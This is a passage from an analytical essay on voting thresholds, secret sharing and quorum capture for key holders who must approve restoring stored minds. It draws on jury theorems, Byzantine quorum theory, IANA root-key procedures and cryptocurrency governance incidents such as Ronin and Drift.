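In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave an older mathematical defence of majority voting. If each voter is more than 50% likely to choose the better of two options, and the voters err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he used this to argue for involving more people in decisions. Nine holders who are each right 70% of the time will reach the right decision by majority vote 90% of the time. (This 70% is the accuracy of their judgement and is unrelated to their 70% chance of survival.) Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse of Condorcet's theorem, because the average opinion improves as a group grows while the most extreme one gets worse.

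*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a proof that a simple majority minimises errors when both options are equally likely to be right beforehand. But the two errors may not do equal harm. Suppose that n holders vote on a restoration and y of them vote yes. Let π be the probability, before the vote, that restoring is right. B is the loss from refusing a restoration that is right, and C is the loss from approving one that is wrong. If restoring is right, each yes vote had probability p and each no vote had probability 1 − p; if it is wrong, these are the other way round. The holders should therefore restore when

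πB × p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y) > (1 − π)C × (1 − p)^y × p^(n − y)

Collecting the powers on one side and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

y > n/2 + ln[(1 − π)C / (πB)] / (2 ln[p / (1 − p)])

With nine holders, p = 0.7, π = 0.5 and a wrongful restoration ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal (C/B = 10), the right-hand side is 5.86, so six holders must agree. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 4.5, so five must agree, which is Condorcet's simple majority. Seven are needed once C/B passes about 13, eight once it passes 69, and nine once it passes 377. Above about 2,050, even a unanimous vote would not justify restoration. More holders must agree if each is less accurate. At p = 0.6 and a ratio of ten, the threshold is eight, but it falls to five if 90% of the proposals that reach the holders are sound.

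The condition that voters be right more often than not is demanding. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that, without prior knowledge of the voters' competence, the theorem is unlikely to hold unless more competent voters get more weight. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for members of unequal ability, which weights their votes. When a member is equally accurate on good and bad proposals, the weight is proportional to ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the member's probability of being right. A holder who is right 90% of the time should then count about 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time.

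A badly chosen threshold can also distort how holders vote. In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) prove that when committee members all want the same thing but the threshold is not the best available, at least one member has a reason to vote against her own judgement. Her vote matters only when the others are exactly one approval short. If all nine holders must agree, that happens only when the other eight approve. With the numbers above, eight approvals greatly outweigh her own doubt, so she should approve too, and the unanimity rule loses much of its value as a safeguard. If six of nine must agree, her vote matters only when the others split five to three, and then she should follow her own judgement.

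The formula also amounts to a required margin. In the main example, yes votes must outnumber no votes by at least three, whether nine holders vote (six to three), seven (five to two) or five (four to one). Dead holders count on neither side. A split key cannot work this way, because a missing share has the same effect as a refusal. A threshold of six may therefore be right when all nine holders are alive and still carry a 27% risk of lockout after the catastrophe. A charter could set the key's threshold at five and require the margin as a separate legal rule, but five holders could then break that rule and open the lock.

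Shared mistakes weaken every version of this calculation. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models accepting or rejecting items such as factual claims and computer programs. Their statistical model divides each judge's error into a part common to all the judges and a part of its own. Among openly available models from different families, the errors had a correlation of about 0.6. By Li and Hai's formula, if holders who are each right 70% of the time shared errors to that degree, even an unlimited number of them would reach the wrong majority decision about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for one holder alone. Asking the same language model several times barely helped.

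Human holders may be more varied, but nine people who rely on the same damage report or the same AI adviser could make much the same mistakes. Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be a warning sign when judges' errors are more closely linked on bad proposals than on good ones. A forged report that fools everyone would produce that pattern. But how harmful the errors were mattered more for choosing a threshold than how closely they were linked. Accounting for the harm reduced the committees' losses by about 13% compared with majority voting, and modelling the shared errors reduced them by only another 3%.

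### What waiting costs

The ratio C/B depends heavily on how bad it is to refuse. Postponing a restoration carries a risk even though the stored person does not experience the delay, because the holders age and may be unable to approve it later. This weakens the case for treating B as tiny, in which case the formula would require almost everyone to agree. Ray and Saraswathi model owners who gradually lose access to their keys, and find that the best threshold usually falls over time. They assume this loss rather than measure it, but even a modest rate has a large effect. If each surviving holder has a 5% chance per year of dying or losing their share, and nobody replaces them, the risk of lockout at five of nine rises from 9.9% to 69% after ten years.

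Delay can also harm people who return safely. A woman restored after sixty years may have lost everyone she knew, though she experienced none of that time. B is therefore small only if the delay is short and somebody maintains the copies and replaces lost holders.

Repeated votes create a further danger because supporters can keep bringing back a rejected proposal, and an approval is hard to undo. If approval requires six of nine holders and each is right 70% of the time, they would approve a wrongful restoration in about 2.5% of votes. If the same proposal came back twenty times and the holders judged it afresh each time, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. In practice, holders who rejected a proposal once will mostly reject it again, so the true risk would be lower. A charter could reduce it further by requiring new evidence before another vote.

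### The cost of reaching agreement

None of these calculations includes the effort of getting holders to agree. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made that effort central to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider two costs a person expects from group decisions. External costs are the harms that other people's choices impose on her. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, when she can block anything. Decision-making costs are the time and effort spent on bargaining, which rise with the number who must agree. If all nine holders must agree, each can hold out for concessions, whereas if any four are enough, the others can replace one who demands too much.

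The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. *The Costs of Decision-Making* notes that a dictator would be the most efficient if only decision-making costs counted. *The ambiguity of determining the optimal majority* (2026) points out that the total may be lowest at an extreme, making either private choice or unanimity best, and that several different majorities may be equally good.

Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want a higher threshold for decisions that could take away their basic rights than for other decisions. A charter might require eight of nine holders to approve deleting a stored copy, but only two to approve repairs to a vault. Buchanan and Tullock also think people can agree on fair rules more easily while they don't know which side of later disputes they will be on. After a catastrophe, everybody would know whose friends and opponents were in storage, so it makes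 sense to settle the thresholds beforehand. Even then, Buchanan and Tullock doubt that their analysis applies to societies split into permanent, unequal camps.

In their view, requiring a simple majority (51% of voters) is hardly better than requiring 49%, unless one of the costs changes sharply at the halfway point. In decisions about restoration, one of the costs does change sharply there.

### Two groups and two versions

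If any four of nine holders can authorise a restoration, four could authorise a woman's March backup while four others, cut off from the first group, authorise her August backup. This could happen even if everyone acted in good faith. Any two groups of k holders drawn from n have at least 2k − n members in common. If 2k is greater than n, any two quorums therefore share at least one holder, who can refuse to approve a second version. With nine holders, the smallest threshold that guarantees this overlap is five.

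The safeguard fails if the shared holder is dishonest and approves both versions. Malkhi and Reiter worked out stricter conditions for data stored on several servers, some of which may be "Byzantine", meaning they may do anything, including lie. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) still uses their definitions. If up to f holders may be dishonest, any two quorums must share at least f + 1 members, so at least one shared member is honest. This requires k to be at least (n + f + 1)/2. The dishonest holders may also refuse to take part, so the remaining n − f must be enough for a quorum. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f. Two of nine holders can therefore be dishonest without defeating the safeguard, if the threshold is six or seven.

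This assumes that holders sign each approval digitally, so that a dishonest holder can hide an earlier approval but cannot forge one. Without signatures, the second group has to rely on what the shared members tell it. The two groups must then share at least 2f + 1 members, so that at least f + 1 honest members give the same account and outnumber the dishonest ones. The threshold becomes (n + 2f + 1)/2, and n must be greater than 4f. With nine holders, of whom two may be dishonest, seven must agree.

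Malkhi and Reiter's conditions also cover groups that might turn dishonest together. Even with signatures, no three such groups can together include every holder. The nine holders in the example come from three regions, so if a faction might control everyone in any one region, no voting rule can guarantee both an available quorum and the absence of rival versions. Adding a fourth region would make such a rule possible.

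More holders usually make lockout less likely as well. If each holder is more likely than not to survive, the chance that no quorum survives shrinks towards zero as the system grows, a property that Malkhi, Reiter and Wool (2000) name after Condorcet in *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems*. With only nine holders, protecting against rival versions carries a high risk of lockout, 27% with a threshold of six and 54% with a threshold of seven. A charter could keep the threshold at five and require a fixed wait before each approved restoration, so that the other holders could report an earlier one. But if the catastrophe had cut the regions off from one another, those reports might not arrive in time.

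## When key holders are dead or cannot be reached

If five of the nine holders die, the four survivors may still be able to change the charter so that three of them make a quorum, and a court might accept the change. But they can't do the same to a key that needs five shares, because in Shamir's scheme four shares contain no information about the key. Holders can lower a cryptographic threshold only while enough of them are alive to meet the old one, or by using something they prepared before the catastrophe.

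### Counting fewer members

In 2005, the US House of Representatives adopted a rule that lets it lower its quorum when too few members can attend. The Constitution requires a majority of the House for a quorum. The House already left dead members out of that calculation, but an attack that hospitalized hundreds of members could still have stopped its work. Under the 2005 rule, the House first calls its members for 72 hours. If too few come, the Speaker receives an official report on the absentees, and the House makes a second call lasting 24 hours. A majority of those who answer the second call is then a quorum. If 35 of 435 members answered, 18 would be enough to do business, and ten of those 18 could pass a bill.

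Critics object that a House rule cannot lower the quorum the Constitution sets, because a member in hospital is still a member. They add that the few who could reach the chamber might all come from one region or party. Defenders reply that the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, and that without this one there might be no working House. The drafters of a restoration charter could avoid the constitutional objection by writing the reduced quorum into the charter itself, but they would still have to decide when a missing key holder stops counting toward the total.

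### The cryptographers who lost a key

On 21 November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, announced that it had voided an election because nobody could decrypt the tally. Its members had voted online for a month using Helios, a system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were necessary, but one trustee irretrievably lost theirs (IACR, 2025).

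The IACR had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* reports that the cryptographers considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Their choice was also limited by the voting software, Helios. According to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Helios did not offer a threshold below the full number of trustees, although other programmers had probably built versions that did.

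If each trustee has, for example, a 2% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 5.9% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule 0.12% of the time. The association has since chosen 2 of 3, so two trustees could now collude. It also promised its trustees a clear written procedure. A year earlier, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had observed that human trustees in such elections rarely understand their responsibilities clearly.

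The second vote ran until 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. IACR now lists four officers and three directors whose terms began in 2026, matching the seven posts up for election. The voters could vote again, so the mistake delayed the result by only about a month. Stored minds could not supply new copies of themselves if the keys to the existing copies were lost.

### How the internet's root key is protected

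When a computer looks up an internet address, it can check a chain of digital signatures to make sure nobody has altered the answer. The chain starts from one key, the root key-signing key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at guarded facilities, and has published detailed rules for what to do when people needed to use it are missing.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a facility's seven "crypto officers", who are outsiders from the technical community, to activate a device. A separate group of seven holds shares of a backup key, which any five of them can rebuild. They would be needed if every device failed, because the backup key decrypts the stored copies of the root key.

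Each officer has a metal key to a safe deposit box inside the facility, where a smartcard is kept. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the people watching. In an emergency, staff can therefore get and use the cards without the officers. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff should reschedule if there is time, and have the officers send their metal keys by courier if they can. Otherwise staff film the event and drill open the boxes to get the three cards they still need.

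Drilling removes much of the protection against collusion. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) puts the chance of a colluding group at less than one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. Normal activation requires three of the seven officers and one person in each of four staff positions. If two people are available for each position and each person's honesty is independent of the others', the chance that enough of them are dishonest is about one in three million, but it rises to about one in 11,000 when the officers are not needed.

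The share holders keep their cards in bank boxes or similar places, and must prove once a year that they still have them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) says each should also name an emergency contact. If a holder disappears, staff must try every known way of reaching them and recovering the share. A replacement can take over the old share if its sealed bag shows no sign of tampering. Otherwise staff should treat the share as compromised. Issuing a completely new set of shares requires all seven holders to attend, although no contract obliges them to do anything.

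IANA plans separately for the permanent loss of two to four shares and for the loss of more than four, probably because rebuilding the backup key takes five shares, so someone who found five lost ones could do it. If three of the seven shares disappear, the four remaining holders cannot rebuild the key, but the working devices still contain it, so staff can issue new shares. A restoration key that exists only as shares could not be recovered this way.

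If the devices fail and the share holders are unavailable, IANA's last resort is for staff to generate a new root key and publish it for the world's computers to trust. This works because the root key is only used for signing, and a new key can sign the same things again. An archive of encrypted minds could not recover this way, because a new key cannot decrypt a mind encrypted with the old one.

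### What the root key's keepers have practised

The officers get regular practice because the root key is needed for new signatures every quarter. Aaron Foley, who manages IANA's cryptographic keys, announced the 61st ceremony for 30 April 2026 and reserved the following day as a backup (Foley, 2025). The staff therefore know well in advance whether officers can come.

Long absences of key holders need separate preparation. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, IANA added a procedure in which staff make extra signatures in advance, store them securely and release each one when it is due. An archive could copy this only by approving restorations before anyone knew which ones would be needed.

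Operators also have practice in replacing the key on a planned schedule, but the process is slow. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, reports that a key made in 2023 had to be retired because the devices protecting it were no longer supported. Its successor was made in 2024 on another manufacturer's devices, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* scheduled the switch for 11 October 2026. In an emergency, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) commits to restoring essential operations within 48 hours.

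That figure is a plan, not a measured result. Five share holders seem never to have had to rebuild the backup key after a real loss of every device. The yearly inventory is also weaker evidence than a rehearsal, because a person can prove they have a sealed card without proving that a machine can still read it. An archive's keepers could run a better drill by splitting a test key in the same way, locking a worthless file with it, and asking the holders each year to open the file.

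### Deputies who already have the share

In a legal vote, a succession list is enough to replace a holder who dies, because the next person on the list takes her seat. With a split key, her successor also needs her share, so she has to give the successor a copy while she is alive or leave one where the successor will find it. This must be an exact copy, because a new share would be a different point on Shamir's curve, and she and her successor would then count as two holders.

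Suppose each of the nine holders has a deputy in another city, and every deputy also has a 0.7 chance of surviving and a 0.1 chance of being compromised. A share is now lost only if both people die, so it survives with probability 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. But a faction can get it from either person, which raises the chance of compromise to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

| Arrangement | Lockout | Wrongful restoration |
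|---|---|---|
| Five of nine, no deputies | 9.9% | 0.09% |
| Five of nine, with deputies | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| Six of nine, with deputies | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Seven of nine, with deputies | 4.0% | 0.02% |

Appointing deputies reduces the risk that too few people are available to approve a restoration, but raises the risk that an improper one is approved. Appointing deputies and also raising the threshold from five of nine to seven reduces both risks. Most of this benefit disappears if the deputies work in the same buildings as the holders, since the same bomb would kill both.

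A faction could bribe either the holder or the deputy in each pair, whichever was easier to corrupt, and the holder might never learn that someone had used her share. It could also forge a death certificate, or murder an uncooperative holder whose deputy was willing to help. A careful holder might split her share among three deputies so that any two could rebuild it. No single deputy could then misuse it, but at least two would have to survive for the share to be recovered.

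### Moving the key to new holders

Resharing is the best protection against the slow loss of holders. The current holders pass control of the same key to a new group, which may have a different size and threshold, without assembling the key. When holders do this regularly, cryptographers call it proactive secret sharing.

The earlier example split a key of 11 among five holders with a threshold of three, using remainders after division by 17. Holders 1, 2 and 3 had the shares 5, 13 and 1. Suppose holders 4 and 5 have died, and the survivors want to recruit one new member and let any two of the four recover the key. Each survivor hides their share in a random straight line and privately gives every member of the new group one point on it.

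| New member (x) | From holder 1 (5 + 2x) | From holder 2 (13 + x) | From holder 3 (1 + 6x) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 13 |

Each new member combines the three numbers they received, using the old multipliers 3, −3 and 1. Member 1 gets 3 × 7 − 3 × 14 + 7 = −14, which is 3 after adding 17. The four new shares lie on the line 11 + 9x, although nobody has seen that line. Members 1 and 2 could now recover the key as 2 × 3 − 12 = −6, which is 11 after adding 17.

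The survivors then have to destroy their old shares, because any three old shares would still recover the key. Once they do, only the dead holders' two shares remain, which is one too few to recover it.

A dishonest holder could ruin the new shares by handing out inconsistent numbers. Shoup (2025) presents a way to encrypt the numbers for each recipient so that others can verify them. He does not claim it is the most efficient method, but it is simple to program and suits occasional resharing among groups of up to about 13, such as nine holders who reshare once a year.

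Regular resharing greatly reduces the risk of lockout over a long wait. If 5% of holders drop out each year, replacing them annually keeps the risk in a five-of-nine scheme at 9.9%, while without replacement it rises to 69% after ten years. The chance of losing five of the nine in one ordinary year, before anyone could replace them, is about one in 30,000.

Resharing the key takes five participants, so four survivors cannot begin it. If six survive, they should reshare the key before they discuss any restoration, because two more deaths would leave too few holders to use it. An attacker's best opportunity is to control the news that reaches the holders. Five honest holders who believe that the other four are dead might reshare the key to a group that includes the attacker's recruits. Once the five had destroyed their old shares, the excluded holders could not use the key with their four shares.

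### Thresholds that fall after a silence

A charter could require five approvals in normal times, four after a year without contact and three after two years. A legal rule can set this out in one sentence, but making a key's threshold fall over time, as in Intelsat's 60-day rule, requires spare shares and someone to release them on schedule. Whoever sets up the system calculates two extra points on the same curve as the holders' shares and gives them to a timekeeper. The timekeeper publishes one after a year of silence, so that any four holders can reconstruct the key, and the other a year later, so that any three can.

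Some Bitcoin wallets have thresholds that fall over time without a timekeeper, because the computers in the Bitcoin network check the date before they accept a payment. Decryption doesn't need anyone's acceptance, so no similar check can stop it from happening too early.

The drafters have to choose the timekeeper and define silence before the catastrophe. The timekeeper should probably be a group that acts only when several members agree, and its members should live in different places from the holders. Silence might mean that too few holders are sending a signed message each month. An in-person meeting would be a poor test, because a pandemic or travel ban could keep living holders away for longer than the time limit.

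An attacker could silence holders without killing them, by detaining them or cutting cables, or could bribe the timekeeper to act early. A faction that controls a few holders could instead keep the threshold from falling by sending a message every month while refusing every restoration. The timekeeper also cannot take back a published share. If five missing holders return, they can issue new shares, but a thief who had already collected four old ones would have the key. In the nine-holder example, lowering the threshold from five to three raises the risk of wrongful restoration from 0.09% to 5.3%.

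### Puzzles that take years to solve

A time lock uses a calculation, rather than a person, to delay access to a message. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a puzzle that hides a message behind a very long series of squarings. Each squaring starts from the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of a large number used in the calculation and must destroy them, because they provide a shortcut.

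It is hard to predict how long such a puzzle will last. Rivest published one in 1999 that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. A large quantum computer could find the prime factors and skip the wait.

The time-lock puzzle should contain one spare share and never the whole key, or whoever solved it could read every stored copy. Anyone can work on the puzzle while the holders are still alive, so an attacker can start the day it appears. To get around this, the holders can reshare the key every year, replacing all their shares and locking a spare from the new set in a new puzzle that should take much longer than a year to solve. By the time an attacker solves an old puzzle, the share inside works only with shares that the holders have destroyed. After a catastrophe the resharing stops, and the survivors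 can eventually get an extra share by solving the last puzzle, provided they have the electricity to run a computer for years. If an attacker's computer is fast enough to solve a puzzle within the year, the attacker gets a current share and needs one fewer from the holders.

### Five dead out of nine

If the catastrophe kills all three holders in one region and two in another, the four survivors are one share short. Most lockouts in the nine-holder example happen this way. The total risk of lockout is 9.9%, and exactly four holders survive in 7.4% of cases, so one reliable extra share would prevent about three-quarters of all lockouts.

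The four survivors should begin with work that needs no key. They can ask custodians to move encrypted copies out of damaged buildings, repair the disks and make more copies. This gives them time to search for the dead holders' shares, which are much easier to find if each holder recorded where theirs was kept. If each of the five dead holders had a deputy in another city, and each deputy independently had a 70% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one deputy survived is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.

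If the search fails, the four surviving key holders have to wait for a timekeeper or a puzzle to release the spare shares. The first spare share gives them the five they need, but all four must agree, so each has a veto. Once they have the second, any three of them can act. The number of people legally required to approve should drop on the same dates. Otherwise, the four might be able to open the archive without having the legal right to, or the reverse.

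If nobody planned for the loss of key holders, the copies stay locked no matter how the survivors vote. Only breaking the cipher would unlock them, and that would unlock them for everyone.

### Two groups, each presuming the other dead

Now suppose that nobody has died, but the catastrophe has cut communication between five holders in the east and four in the west. After a year without contact, each group presumes that the other is dead. The eastern group could act all along, and the timekeeper's rule or a solved puzzle now lets the western group act too. The two groups could restore the same woman from different backups, even though both had followed the charter exactly.

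Lowering the threshold from five to four removes the guarantee that any two quorums share a member, and lowering it to three would let each of the three regions act alone. Counting only the key holders who answer a call has the same flaw, because three of five holders in the east and three of four in the west would both be majorities.

A longer wait makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the other holders cannot tell a dead holder from one whose connection has been cut. In 2002, Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that when a failure splits a computer network, its parts cannot all keep answering requests and also guarantee that their answers agree. Drafters likewise have to choose whether a group of holders cut off from the others should be able to act, at the risk of contradicting them, or remain unable to act.

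A puzzle is the worst mechanism here, because both groups can solve it. A timekeeper who publishes spare shares is no better if both groups can read them. It would be safer to give each spare privately to one group and never to the other. The overlap condition then has to count the spares. With n holders, s spares and a threshold of k, two separated groups cannot both act if 2k is greater than n + s. A threshold of five of nine therefore allows no spares, while six of nine allows up to two, since 12 is greater than 11.

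With a six-of-nine rule and two private spares, four survivors could open the archive with the timekeeper's help, and the east and west could never both open it. The chance of lockout would be 2.5% if the timekeeper survived, compared with 27% for a six-of-nine rule alone. But four compromised holders and a dishonest timekeeper could also open the archive. If the timekeeper is out of reach, five survivors are locked out, whereas a plain five-of-nine rule would have let them act at once.

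## How one faction can take over a quorum

The 0.09% risk of wrongful restoration with a five-of-nine quorum was calculated by assuming that each holder has the same small, independent chance of being compromised. A real faction would start with the holders who are easiest to bribe, deceive or intimidate, and stop once it had enough. How many it needs depends on whether it wants the holders to act or to do nothing.

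### Authorising and blocking

A faction that wants to restore its own supporters must control k of the n holders (authorising capture). A faction that wants to keep its opponents in storage must control n − k + 1 holders, so that the rest cannot reach k (blocking capture). The table uses the example's 10% chance that a faction controls any given holder.

| Threshold | Holders needed to authorise | Chance | Holders needed to block | Chance |
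|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | under 0.00001% | 1 | 61% |

Raising the threshold from five to seven makes a faction about 300 times less likely to control enough votes to authorise a restoration, but about 60 times more likely to control enough to block one. L2BEAT's *Stages update*, from a group that rates the security of blockchain networks, makes the same point about a council of 13 that corrects false records. If all 13 must agree, an attacker can prevent a correction by bribing one member.

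Deaths among the holders make blocking even easier. If seven of the nine survive, any three can block a decision that needs five approvals, and any one can block a decision that needs seven. If compromised survivors always refuse, the risk that a legitimate restoration fails rises from 21% when five of the nine must approve to 71% when seven must.

The same gap appears when votes are weighted. On the Cosmos Hub, a blockchain whose operators vote in proportion to the money they have staked, operators with a third of the votes can halt the network, and operators with two-thirds can take it over. In October 2026, four operators together had enough votes to halt it and 16 had enough to take it over, according to *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026).

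Blocking a restoration is less final than authorising one, but capture is harder to detect when it is used to block, because a captured holder who refuses looks much like a cautious one, and a holder who doesn't answer looks like one who has died.

### Five keys at Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain network developed by the game company Sky Mavis. In 2022 its bridge, which held money that users moved in from other networks, paid out when five of nine validators signed. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validator keys. The Axie DAO, a separate organisation, held another.

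In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO for help with heavy traffic, and the DAO let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022, attackers who had deceived a Sky Mavis employee gained control of the company's four keys and used the DAO's permission to get the fifth signature they needed. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea.

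The threshold was meant to force an attacker to compromise at least two organisations, but in practice one was enough. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at only five of nine validators because some kept falling behind the network, so the company was guarding against a form of lockout. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. Any two validators can then block approval, so a company with four keys would have gained a veto that it lacked before.

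Sky Mavis called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to expand from nine to 21 and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators helps only if other people control them. A company with ten of 21 keys and a forgotten permission over an eleventh would have a majority again.

A holder of a restoration key could make the same mistake by letting a colleague's staff sign for them while they are ill. Every such permission should have an end date. If the colleague received a copy of the key share, an end date would not be enough, and the holders would have to reshare the key.

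### Deceived signers at Drift

On 1 April 2026, attackers took over the Security Council of Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. The council's members jointly approved administrative changes. Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift's statement from that day, which described a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers and a loss of about $280 million. Drift (2026) later put the loss at $295 million. Mandiant, a security firm Drift hired to investigate, attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

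Outside analysts at TRM Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), concluded that the attackers tricked council members into signing hidden authorisations in advance, and that a change to the council without any waiting period had removed the last safeguard. They found no bug in the exchange's code. In *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring likewise blames misplaced human trust.

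Drift's planned changes fit that explanation. Signers will use devices reserved for signing and will check what they are approving somewhere other than the main signing screen. Drift is also disabling the feature that kept signed approvals usable later.

An archive's holders can be honest and independent and still authorise a wrongful restoration if they all rely on the same system to show them what they are approving. A holder might think she is approving one woman's return when she is actually approving a new list of holders. Each approval should therefore name the exact stored copy, the machine that will run it and an expiry date. Holders should check those details on equipment from different suppliers, so that whoever controls one supplier can't deceive them all.

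### Filling the seats

A faction that controls appointments to a quorum can take it over without corrupting any members. ENS, which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, has an eight-member security council that can cancel malicious proposals after they pass a vote. In June 2026, ENS members voted on whether to renew the council. The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal* reports that the co-founder Nick Johnson controlled about half of the active voting power. He supported renewing the council but voted against the proposal because he objected to the council's current members. The proposal failed by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million, according to ENS DAO (2026).

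Some delegates called this capture. Johnson was also backing a plan to give a foundation more control over ENS's money, and one council member had said he would prepare a veto if that plan passed mainly on the votes of the founder's allies. Supporters of the plan could also call it capture if an unelected council vetoed a lawful vote.

ENS then elected a new council of eight members, including Johnson. Cancelling a proposal takes five members and blocking a cancellation takes four, so Johnson can do neither alone. The electoral rules matter more than his seat, because anyone with more than half of the votes cast can choose all eight members. *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* (katherine.eth, 2026) explains that candidates were compared in pairs, and the one ranked higher by more voting power won each pairing.

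Such concentration is common in organisations whose members vote with tokens. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that 13 delegates could control half the delegated votes at Compound and 16 could at Uniswap, two other blockchain projects, while a single delegate could at ENS. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and Messias, 2026) traces part of the problem to registration, staking and delegation, which designers introduced to improve security or participation.

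Adding seats is another way to gain control. A faction with four of nine holders is one short of a majority, but adding two allies would give it six of 11. If the charter adds seats and leaves the threshold at five, one ally is enough. Restored minds could become such allies if they get votes. A charter should therefore require more approvals to change the membership than to restore someone. However, five holders with a five-of-nine key could break that rule by resharing the key to anyone they chose.

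A faction can also take over a quorum by borrowing votes. In 2022 an attacker borrowed enough voting power to control Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, for a single transaction and used it to take about $77 million (ENS, 2026). A quorum could prevent this by limiting each vote to members who held a seat before the proposal was introduced.

Threats work best for blocking a decision, because the victims only have to stay silent. If seven of nine holders must approve, a faction has to frighten three of them. Publishing holders' names lets the faction know whom to threaten, and Drift now plans to reveal its signers' identities only to those who need them. But secrecy also stops outsiders from noticing that several holders have the same employer. Giving the names to an outside auditor would be a reasonable compromise, though *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* warns that identity checks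 cannot rule out that a member is acting for somebody else. Spreading holders across countries also helps, since one government might gain control of all the holders in a region.

### Who controls the votes

The simplest way to measure independence is to count controllers instead of keys. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* does this for the councils that oversee certain blockchain networks. It counts all of an entity's addresses as one, then finds the smallest number of entities that can reach the threshold. It also requires at least eight participants and a threshold of 75%.

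Suppose one company controls four of the nine holders, another controls two, and the remaining three are independent. If a restoration requires five approvals, the first company and any one other party can authorise it. If it requires seven, at least three parties must agree, but the first company can block it alone.

Base, a network started by the exchange Coinbase, cites a further requirement that enough council members to block a decision must come from outside the network's main operator. This stops the operator from authorising changes alone, but not from blocking them. To prevent both when k of n holders must approve a decision, no one should control more holders than the smaller of k − 1 and n − k. That limit is four holders when five of nine must approve, but only two when seven of nine must approve.

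The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter can change the result. A voter is critical to a group if the group can act with that voter but not without them. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) defines the normalised index as the number of groups in which a voter is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters.

Suppose a company has four of nine votes, five independent holders have one vote each, and the threshold is five. The company is critical whenever one to four of the independents join it. The independents can form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and the company is critical with all of them except the empty group and the full group, which makes 30 times. Each independent is critical twice, once when it joins only the company and once when it joins only the other four independents. The total is 30 + 5 × 2 = 40, so the company has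 30/40, or 75%, of the power with 44% of the votes.

| Threshold | Company's index | Each independent's index | Can the company block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 75% | 5% | No |
| 7 of 9 | 35% | 13% | Yes |
| 8 of 9 | 23% | 15% | Yes |

As the threshold rises, the company gains a veto, but its index falls because the other members' votes are also needed more. Charter drafters who looked only at the index would miss the veto. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) notes a similar limit in its own measure, which gives the same score to a nine-member body that needs five votes and to one that needs all nine.

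The index also treats every combination of voters as equally likely, so it doesn't account for secret alliances. If the company controls one of the independents, as Sky Mavis in effect did, its real index under a five-of-nine rule is 100%. The US would also have an index of 100% on ordinary questions in MacAskill's proposed AI project, where it would hold 52% of the votes.

### What the defences cost

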